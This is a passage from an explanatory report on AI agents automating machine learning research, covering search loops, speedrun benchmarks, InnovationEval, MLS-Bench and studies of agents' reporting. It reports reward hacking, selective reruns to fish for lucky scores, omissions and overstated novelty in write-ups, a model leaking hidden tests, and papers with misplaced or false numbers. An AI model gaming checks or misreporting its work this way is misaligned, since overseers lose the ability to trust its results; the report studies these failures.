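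Another weakness of evolutionary search is that it selects ideas by their scores and ignores the reasons for them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an idea that fails because the gradients become too large. A search based on scores may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent that reads the training logs can fix the settings and try the idea again.

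### Training a model to have better ideas

The search did not change the models' weights. The Stanford team also used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. In each round, the model wrote 256 post-training ideas or 128 pretraining ideas. The reward for each idea was its score, or zero if its code failed.

Over 40 rounds, the average accuracy for post-training ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%. That is still below the unchanged program's 48.0%, partly because failed ideas count as zero. But the best idea in each round did not improve, and researchers care most about the best idea because they can discard the rest.

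For example, suppose a safe idea runs 95% of the time and reaches 50% accuracy. If failed runs count as zero, its average score is 47.5%. A bold idea runs only 40% of the time. When it runs, it usually reaches 45%, but one time in ten it reaches 65%. Its average score is 18.8%, so training makes it rarer. Yet in 256 attempts, the bold idea would reach 65% about ten times, and the safe idea never would.

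The real model did come to favour safer ideas. At the start, 51 of its 128 pretraining ideas made one of two simple changes, either swapping the method that rescales values inside the network or averaging saved copies of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 did. This narrowing is much like the entropy collapse that GRPO causes in other tasks. The model also learned to think for less time before answering, because ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often. The team tried penalising similar ideas and rewarding longer output, but saw no clear benefit in the early rounds and stopped.

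### Speed tests and the room left for improvement

Anthropic gives every model it releases the same optimisation task. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

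The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code. The human estimate covers only one day's work, so it doesn't show how Mythos Preview compares with an expert who has a month. The task also probably rewards good engineering more than new ideas about how models learn.

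Agents achieve much less when people have already found the easy gains. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people by their "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement in the nanoGPT speedrun takes people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Six models started from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. So even the best agent was more cost-effective than a person only for gains of up to a little over 1%.

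METR considers the cost of the human work very uncertain. It also learned from interviews that the contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. So people use trial and error on this problem too, and they seem to have gained more from it in this test.

Newer models have come closer to the human record on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of minutes. Agents may change only the optimiser (the method for updating the model's weights), the starting weights, the training schedule and some other settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, using around 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, beating a human result of 2,990.

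Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compared 18 models. By then the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, and none of the models matched it. Claude Fable 5 came closest, cutting the starting 3,290 steps to 2,726, or 81.7% of the way to the record. It got only about 41% of the way in the first day and made the rest of its progress over nearly eight more days, so it didn't level off as quickly as the models in the Stanford search.

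This comparison also shows that a fast score doesn't make all models equally good. The table gives the best run for three of them.

| Model | Experiments | Days | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 35.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5 but made less progress. The models used different scaffolds, which may account for some of the difference, but progress clearly depends on more than the number of experiments.

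METR uses a constrained version of the contest, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test models before release. It tried the test on Claude Mythos 5.1 in its September 2026 evaluation. In November, it called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because Mythos 5.2 did well on this test. METR also relied on information from Anthropic, which had the chance to edit the published summary. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but it was unsure.

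### Improving the agent that runs the loop

Agents can also use the loop to improve other research agents. Weco AI sells AIDE, an agent that works on machine learning programs. AI Engineer describes AIDE as searching a tree of possible programs, where each promising version branches into further ones. In July 2026, Weco reported on AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites an inner agent's code, tests each rewrite on a fixed budget and keeps the improvements.

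The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports that the outer agent produced seven versions of the inner agent in eight days without human help. The result beat a scaffold that, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), experts had tuned by hand for two years.

The outer agent judged each version by a hidden score that the inner agent couldn't game. Over eight days, the inner agent's rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%, although reducing it wasn't the aim. This is probably because a version that spends its time gaming the visible score makes less real progress on the hidden one, so the outer agent tends to discard it.

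Weco calls this the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. But the outer agent improved a scaffold, not the language model inside it, and the evidence comes from Weco, which makes the product. Comparing the agent's eight days with people's two years is also a little unfair, because the people probably spent much of that time working out what a good research agent should look like.

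### Two tests on AI safety problems

The most detailed comparisons with human researchers come from two studies by the Anthropic Fellows Program. Both concern AI safety, so they are evidence about how well the loop works, but not about whether it can improve capabilities. The loop may work better for capabilities research, since Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes safety problems as often "fuzzier".

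In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

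Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. The agents shared their code and findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000.

The people had far fewer hours and only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring system, so the 97% is probably somewhat inflated. But the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which they had used to develop it. The researchers retuned its settings for these tasks without changing the method. This is good evidence that the agents had found a method that works beyond one dataset.

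Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had.

The agents did worse when they had to follow a set sequence of steps. They rushed untested ideas into full training runs, whereas when they were free to choose, they first ran an experiment that took little compute to check the main assumption. They also did much worse with a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work and the agents wasted compute on them. So the agents' success depended on reacting to results as well as on the number of ideas.

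*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, then proposed training methods for a small model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

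The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the team measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't do well by improving only on the easiest benchmarks.

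Twenty-eight safety researchers, with 2.5 years of experience on average, had up to eight hours to develop ideas for the same benchmarks. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

This result doesn't show that the agents started with better ideas, because the people couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat the result as a direct comparison either. The result does show how much an agent gains from testing its ideas.

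They then gave the agents in 30 new runs an idea from an experienced researcher to start from, and let the agents in 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Agents in the first group had to try the researcher's idea but could abandon it if something else worked better. All the agents also had access to the same survey of published research, which gave them other human ideas, so the experiment shows only that one extra suggestion from a researcher didn't help.

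The check on general abilities was loose. All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of the problems. These drops passed the check because the test was too small to distinguish them from chance. A company trying to build a more capable model might find them unacceptable. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the research group Arcadia Impact, warns more broadly that the scores agents optimise often fail to capture the intent of the task.

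### How much was tuning and how much was new

A loop can improve a score by tuning, which means changing the program's existing settings, or by adding something new to the method. The Stanford team had a model sort every idea from its searches into these two groups. Post-training is measured by accuracy, where higher is better, and pretraining by loss, where lower is better.

| Task and model | Share of ideas that were tuning | Best tuning idea | Best idea that needed new code |
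|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, GPT-5 | 5.0% | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 69.4% | 67.4% |
| Post-training, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| Pretraining, GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.195 | 3.170 |
| Pretraining, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.208 | 3.208 |
| Pretraining, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.147 | 3.141 |

Most ideas went beyond tuning, and in four of the six searches the best idea did too. But the highest post-training score came from the model that tuned the most. The line between tuning and a new method isn't very sharp. That model's winning idea counts as tuning even though it dropped two parts of GRPO, presumably because the starting code already had an option for dropping them.

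Ideas that needed new code were also riskier. In pretraining, GPT-5's tuning ideas had an average loss of 3.254, almost the same as the starting program's 3.255. Its ideas that needed new code averaged a much worse 3.894, but they included its best result. To benefit from ideas like these, an agent needs many attempts that each use little compute.

Some of the new ideas were good enough that researchers had recently published similar ones. Opus 4.5 proposed mixing information from the previous two or three pieces of text into each position before the network's attention step, which resembles a published design called the canon layer. Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding answers for differing from others in their group, which is similar to a method in a recent paper. Other proposals sounded clever but didn't help. For example, Sonnet's plan to work out which pieces of the question contributed most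 to a right answer, and train harder on those, scored 45.2%, below the starting program.

The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study did more than tune old methods, though most of their ideas were simple. One method trained the strong model first on the examples its teacher was most confident about, then on all the examples at a lower learning rate, and recovered 68% of the gap. A more unusual method kept the examples whose labels best matched the way the strong model already grouped similar text, and recovered 75%. Several of the agents' successes were in directions the researchers had expected to fail.

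Agents that had a survey of the literature mostly refined what they had read. Chen, Wen and Kirchner examined 1,601 proposed methods. Among those addressing models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% used the same basic approach as a 2023 paper. Among those addressing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

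This narrowness didn't seem to hurt. The variety of ideas declined slightly during the runs while scores kept rising, and starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help. Variety mattered much more in the April study, perhaps because good methods already existed for the August problems and agents could get far by refining them.

Two further runs in August accepted only methods that a model judged novel enough. This raised the winning methods' novelty ratings from about 40 to about 65 out of 100, while human ideas for the same problems scored about 40. The novel methods did at least as well as the earlier winners on the scores that agents were optimising. In a separate test with simulated conversations, one did much better than the earlier winner and the other did worse. Agents can move away from familiar methods when they have to, at least on these two problems, but novelty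 doesn't make a method more likely to do well beyond the score it was optimised for.

### Which gains survive at larger scale

A company cares about a gain on a small model mainly because it might also appear on a large one. The Stanford team didn't test this, and there is reason to doubt that its best post-training result would carry over. The correction and the cap that Sonnet removed matter most when a model learns from answers written by an older version of itself. Large training runs often use such answers to keep all their chips busy, so Sonnet's simpler rule might do worse there.

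Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels by combining them with the strong model's own leanings. On the production data, Sonnet 4's leanings were too weak to correct much.

That was a single attempt with one method, and the researchers suspect that a better way of asking Sonnet 4 for its preferences would have helped. But they also think the failure reflects a wider tendency of agents to exploit features of the particular data and models they work with. The score also left out other things companies need, such as whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits their existing systems.

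Testing on small models can also hide good ideas. In the same study, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. They might have worked on larger models, but an agent that discards everything that fails at small scale wouldn't test them there.

The August results held up better. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The mix of benchmarks seems to be one reason, since agents that optimised a single benchmark didn't find a method that generalised. But the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were small by the standards of leading companies.

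The alternative is to run the loop on a large model from the start. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. To limit the resources each attempt used, they let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The model trained with the best one scored 65% on a safety test, compared with 72% for the released model. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets.

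## Inventing a new training method from scratch

In the searches described in the previous section, an agent started from a working program and kept any change that raised the score. Owen and Bye set a harder goal in InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each. The agent had to develop a new post-training method and aimed to match the gain that a team of 11 researchers had reported in January 2026 for their own method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which the agent had never seen.

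### How SDPO learns from mistakes

SDPO addresses a weakness of GRPO, which gives each answer a single score. A program that fails its tests scores 0, whether the whole approach was wrong or just one character. Running the program often produces an error message too, but GRPO makes no use of it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the message by having the model go back over its own work:

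1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The system collects feedback on each answer, such as an error message or a failed test. If another answer in the group was right, the feedback can include that answer.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then goes through its original answer. It doesn't write a new one. At each point it calculates how likely each possible next word would have been if it had seen the feedback first.
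4. Training moves the model's ordinary predictions towards these predictions made with hindsight.

In one example, the task is to write a short program that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model's program stops just before *n* + 1, so it includes *n*. The feedback is "Don't include n." Almost all of the program is fine, and given the feedback, the model would change only a few pieces of it.

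Both methods give each token (a word or part of a word) an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages it. In the version of GRPO that Hübotter and colleagues used, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the two are:

GRPO advantage = answer's score − group's average score

SDPO advantage = log(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

As an invented example, suppose the model gave the "+" in "*n* + 1" a probability of 0.9 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after. The token's advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The closing bracket that belonged there might go from 0.05 to 0.85, an advantage of about +2.8. Tokens whose probability doesn't change have an advantage of zero, so training doesn't adjust them. GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage, and would score only the tokens the model wrote.

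GRPO also learns nothing when every answer in a group is wrong. SDPO can still learn from the error messages in that case, but without them it learns nothing either.

Training adjusts only the predictions made without the feedback. If it adjusted both sets, the model could make them agree by learning to ignore the feedback. The method adds only modest computation, because checking an existing answer is much faster than writing one.

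On competitive programming problems, with error messages as feedback, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct answer from the same group of attempts, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%.

The results behind that second average vary a lot. It covers two models on five subjects, and after five hours of training SDPO was ahead in seven of the ten comparisons and about three points behind in the other three. More than half of the average gain came from one model on chemistry, where accuracy was 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. SDPO finished behind with both models on biology, so a researcher who tried it only on that subject might well have dropped it.

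*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) builds on SDPO by combining it with GRPO, using GRPO for right answers and SDPO for wrong ones.

### The agents' task and budget

Owen and Bye tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent started with code for a strong existing method and had to find a better one. It had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop. It had no internet access, so it couldn't look up SDPO.

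Post-training experiments use up a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours quickly. Each run in Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use comparison took four GPUs about six hours, or 24 GPU-hours. At that rate an agent could do about 125 runs, or test about 40 ideas if it ran each one three times to average out chance. The Stanford search that beat GRPO on mathematics tried 500 ideas. An agent with this budget can test more ideas by using smaller or shorter runs, but then has to judge whether the results will hold up in larger or longer ones.

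### Why Sol's 35% became 15%

Of the two models, only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous count, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye then made two adjustments.

The first was for speed, because Sol's method made training significantly slower. Comparing it with the baseline after the same number of training steps gives it more training time, which can raise a score by itself. In Hübotter and colleagues' chemistry tests, Qwen3-8B reached 65.9% after one hour of ordinary GRPO and 74.5% after five. Owen and Bye therefore compared scores at similar training times.

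The second adjustment removed gains that didn't come from a better method. Both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, and neither made this clear in its write-up. If scores typically vary by one point, the best of ten identical runs would appear to achieve more than 40% of SDPO's 3.6-point gain on science and tool use.

After both adjustments, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Even 15% overstates how much Sol invented, because the improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

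### When the model already knew the method

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Owen and Bye instead used them to test whether a model that already has the idea can get the gain.

| Model | Access to the SDPO paper | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Reached 15% of SDPO's gain after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Partly rebuilt SDPO and got the highest score, but fell short of the original |
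| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, gave up on it and fell short |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Full text provided | Fell short |

Astra never mentioned SDPO in its account of the method, but it searched the starting code for the name. Owen and Bye think memorisation explains most of Astra's score. Astra is also a stronger model in general, which may explain some of its lead over Sol. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol on Epoch AI's index of overall capability.

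Fable 5 couldn't match the published result even when it had the paper and didn't have to invent anything. So a lack of ideas can't be the only thing limiting these models.

Part of the difficulty may be that the idea alone isn't enough to make SDPO work well. Hübotter and colleagues made training much more stable by keeping the predictions made with hindsight from shifting too quickly and by changing how they measured the disagreement between the two sets of predictions. They also tuned the settings for both SDPO and GRPO. A model that reproduces the main idea but not these details could easily write a version that trains badly.

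SDPO's benefit grows with the size of the model, so an agent that tests it on a small model to save compute could miss most of the gain and draw the wrong conclusion. This may be what happened to Fable 5.1, which abandoned SDPO after several negative experiments. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* made a similar mistake when they dropped good directions after weak tests.

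The models' limitations may not explain all of the shortfall. Published results come from teams that had time to tune their methods, and a skilled engineer given the same paper and budget as the models might not match those results either.

### What one invention can show

InnovationEval is closer to real capabilities research than most of the evidence so far, but it covers a single invention and very few runs. Owen and Bye also chose a method that was already known to work. Most research projects, even those by excellent researchers, don't produce anything as good. If one human project in 50 did, two agents as good as those researchers would both fail 96% of the time. The low scores show that these models can't produce a method as good as SDPO on demand, but few people can either. The scores are weaker evidence of how the models compare with a typical research team.

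This problem affects the follow-up results less. Competent researchers expect to be able to implement a method from its paper, even if they don't always match the published figures.

The models tested are also out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same capability index in November, 8 points above Astra and twice Astra's lead over Sol. No InnovationEval result for Fable 5.2 seems to be public yet. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand the test, but they will need a different target invention because recent models already know this one.

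### Invention across 140 smaller problems

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reliance on one example by testing agents on 140 tasks across 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent must improve one component, such as the optimiser or the training objective, and cannot change the rest of the program. It sees complete code for at least three human-designed methods, including the strongest ones that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce. Its own method must work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

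The worst human method in each task scores 0 and the best scores 50. For measures with no upper limit, the formula is

score = 100 × (3^*g* − 1) / (3^*g* + 1)

where *g* is the new method's improvement over the worst human method, divided by the best human method's improvement over it. A method that improves twice as much as the best human one has *g* = 2 and scores 80. Lyu and colleagues combine the settings with a geometric mean, which punishes failure in any one of them.

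The best human methods average 42.6, because the method that wins in one setting often loses in another. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, the highest of the five models tested on all the tasks. Its first attempts averaged 28.1, so testing and revising helped. The table shows the overall average and the areas closest to building language models.

| Area | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
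|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 |
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| Systems and efficiency | 45.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the best human methods in the first three areas, which is better than the overall result suggests. But the agents had been given the code for those methods, so a score near the human level doesn't show that an agent invented anything. An agent that resubmitted the best human method unchanged every time would have scored 42.6 overall, so on average the agents' supposedly new methods were worse than programs they already had.

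Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Components that were actually new were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why they should help. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried the boldest changes, while Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus tended to search for better settings and describe this as discovering a method.

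Lyu and colleagues also asked the models to optimise the existing program instead of inventing a method. The three weaker models scored higher, especially after several rounds, so tuning was clearly easier for them than invention. The scores of the two strongest models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, hardly changed, which may be partly because Opus 4.6 was already doing a lot of tuning when asked to invent a method.

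### More knowledge and more freedom

A lack of knowledge does not seem to have been the models' main problem. Lyu and colleagues tried giving them web search, detailed explanations of the human methods from the original papers, and textbook background. Each brought modest gains at best, no larger than the models got from another few rounds of testing and revising. This fits what happened when Fable 5 had the SDPO paper.

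Giving agents more freedom over their experiments made their results worse. In the standard version of five pretraining tasks, an agent could test its method three times on a model with 345 million parameters. In a second version, it could divide the computing for two of those tests as it chose among up to 20 smaller ones. Lyu and colleagues measured computing as model size multiplied by the amount of training text, so the same budget would allow about 13 tests of a model with 51 million parameters.

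Only GPT-5.4 improved when given this choice, and it used little of the budget. Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse. A good researcher should benefit from the choice, because small tests can rule out bad ideas before a large one. The agents in InnovationEval faced the same kind of decision with a much larger budget, so these results are another reason to think that they are limited by how well they plan experiments as well as by their ideas, though five tasks are a small sample.

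More attempts helped on the easier tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep learning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro never matched the best human method, even with more attempts. Lyu and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search that was given only two of a task's three settings. Its scores held steady or rose on those two but fell on the hidden one.

MLS-Bench gives agents far less opportunity to develop an idea than InnovationEval does. Each agent had 20 actions and three tests per task, and the 140 tasks take about 705 GPU-hours in total, or roughly five each. Few people could invent a good training method under those conditions. The five models also date from early 2026 or before, and several generations of stronger models have followed.

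### Which tests require invention

Other tests can make agents look more inventive than they are, because an agent can often raise its score without a new method. Lyu and colleagues compared 19 other benchmarks and judged that only three fully required one. AIRS-Bench, one of the other 16, compares agents with the best published results on 20 machine learning tasks in seven categories. Beating a published result by choosing better settings or cleaning the data is useful, but it doesn't show that the agent could have come up with SDPO.

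Wu makes a related complaint in *InnovatorBench* that existing tests often count reproducing a known result as success. *InnovatorBench* has 20 tasks on language model research, and each requires working code. The tasks on designing losses and rewards, which define what a model learns from, are the closest to the problem SDPO solved. Others involve building or filtering datasets, where an agent can make progress without changing how the model learns.

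Some evidence suggests that newer models go beyond tuning more often. In a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained speed mostly by shortening the training schedule, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. They couldn't add anything new to the leading program, so they started from an older one. Fable 5 did add new ideas to the leading program.

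The same model, Fable 5, gained nothing in InnovationEval. How long each test takes probably explains much of the difference. The classifier trains so quickly that the evaluation could run each solution 200 times. An agent in InnovationEval could do fewer than 200 runs in total at the size Hübotter and colleagues used.

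## Criticising their own directions and reporting results truthfully

GPT-5.6 Sol's result in InnovationEval fell from 35% of SDPO's gain to 15% only because people at Epoch AI examined the submission in detail. This kind of checking takes hours of skilled work, and an agent's proposals save time only if they save more hours than the checking takes.

Suppose a researcher working alone needs 100 hours to get a result that holds up. An agent takes over the research, but the researcher needs 10 hours to check each of its results. If one in five holds up, each good result takes the researcher 50 hours of checking, half the time of working alone. If only one in twenty holds up, it takes 200 hours, and the researcher would do better alone. But if the agent reliably threw out its own failures, each good result would take only 10 hours of checking in either case.

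An agent has to find the flaws in a plan, preferably before running it, and report when a gain is only noise. It also has to report which parts of an idea are old and which part produced the gain, or a company may build on the wrong part.

### How the agents in InnovationEval described their work

Owen and Bye report that the transcripts show Sol and Claude Fable 5 both recognised that repeating nearly identical training runs would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out.

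Both agents also overstated how new their methods were. They explained their mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work even where their own reasoning showed they had started from it. Claude Fable 5.1 similarly presented one change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to its score.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. That makes them harder to check, because a reader could compare each sentence with the logs and find nothing wrong. The reader has to notice what was left out, such as nine other runs or an earlier paper.

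Owen and Bye think the reruns were probably reward hacking, but they can't tell how far the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent. Their evidence comes from very few runs on one task. However, on software tasks, METR (2026) detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol revealed the hidden tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. METR warns that a scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

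### How equal runs come to look like progress

Suppose an agent changes a training method in a way that makes no difference. The true accuracy is 70% with or without the change, and chance typically moves a run by about one point. The agent runs the baseline once and gets 70.0%. It runs its own method ten times and gets these scores:

69.1, 70.4, 68.8, 70.9, 71.5, 69.6, 70.2, 68.5, 70.7, 70.3

The average is 70.0%, but if the agent reports only its best run, readers see an improvement of 1.5 points. This doesn't take unusual luck. When eleven runs are equally good, each is equally likely to score highest, so the best of the agent's ten will beat the single baseline run ten times out of eleven.

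Selection can inflate results more when a method has several scores. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, whose own study is discussed below, say that the InnovationEval agents submitted the best result for each dataset. Suppose there are five datasets and luck on one is unrelated to luck on the others. An agent that picks the run with the best average gains about 0.7 points from luck. If it instead picks the best score on each dataset, even if the scores come from different runs, it gains about 1.5 points, and no single model achieved the combined result.

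An agent can do this unintentionally, for example by trying ten small variations and keeping the one that scores best. Whether or not it was intentional, the fix is to run the best variation again and report only the new score.

### Examples from Anthropic's own research

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a clearer case of a model repeating measurements to get a lucky result. A user asked the model to make a program faster. After it finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, and gave many of them names like "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted that the typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but recorded a reading of 7.473 as "NEW BEST".

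That reading is 1.4% faster than the typical time, or about two standard deviations. If the timings follow a bell curve, 160 runs of the same code will include at least one reading that fast about 97% of the time. The model seems to have known that the reading was due to luck, since its notes also contain the phrase "same code, lucky measurement".

In another example, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting code from one kind of AI chip to another. The user caught four factual errors, asked twice for fact-checking, and still found mistakes afterwards. The model also mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished.

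A third user asked whether Anthropic's own interface accepts two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory answers and supported the second with an outdated line of documentation it recalled from memory. It ran a test only when the user asked it to, and the test showed that the second answer was wrong.

Anthropic found these examples by searching internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But it considers them representative of known weaknesses that several employees had been working on for months. It doubts that better prompting or more persistent feedback would generally solve these weaknesses. The outside testers who gave the model an unpublished machine learning task had similar complaints, including that it tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

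People can overrate a model's work too. In the first weeks of internal use, several claims circulated that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

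Some shrinkage is expected because Anthropic focused on positive claims, a bias it acknowledges. Still, a company that planned its research around first impressions would have overestimated the model.

### Numbers that belong to a different experiment

*Into the Unknown* had nine agents each write 15 papers on open scientific problems, and an automated judge checked every paper against the agent's code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed this integrity check. The judge found mismatches between the paper and the code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing and materials science, so these results are indirect evidence about AI capabilities research.

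The check is strict, since one failed criterion is enough to fail a paper. But six of the nine agents also failed on every paper when *Into the Unknown* required them to pass only 90% of the criteria. Of the other three, GPT-6 Astra passed the strict check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The older Claude Opus 5 passed on none, so models may be improving. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and a model might grade its own work more leniently.

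*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures and checked the judge by regrading 30 of the papers with another company's model, running in different software. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The ranking is therefore more believable than the count of 114 failures, although 30 papers are too few to settle the order of individual agents.

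They also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers back to the agents' files by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and a minority had no source at all. The criteria for open cheating, such as typing results directly into the code, were almost never met.

Misplaced numbers mislead a reader as much as invented ones do, and are harder for a program to catch. A check that only tests whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts between 87% and 95% of the misplaced ones.

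Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also checks whether the text around a number points to the right result. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it approved. But it approved only 23% of the numbers it checked, so a person would still have to check the rest, most of which were also correct. A language model given the same evidence approved more of the correct numbers but also about three times as many misplaced ones.

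### The AI Scientist and its automated reviewer

If people don't have time to read every paper, a model could review them first. The best-known attempt is part of The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that thinks of an idea, runs the experiments, writes a paper and then reviews it. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how the reviewer works:

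1. A model reviews the paper five times, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
2. The reviews list strengths and weaknesses and score the paper for soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality.
3. The model then takes the role of the senior reviewer at a conference, reads all five reviews and decides whether to accept the paper.

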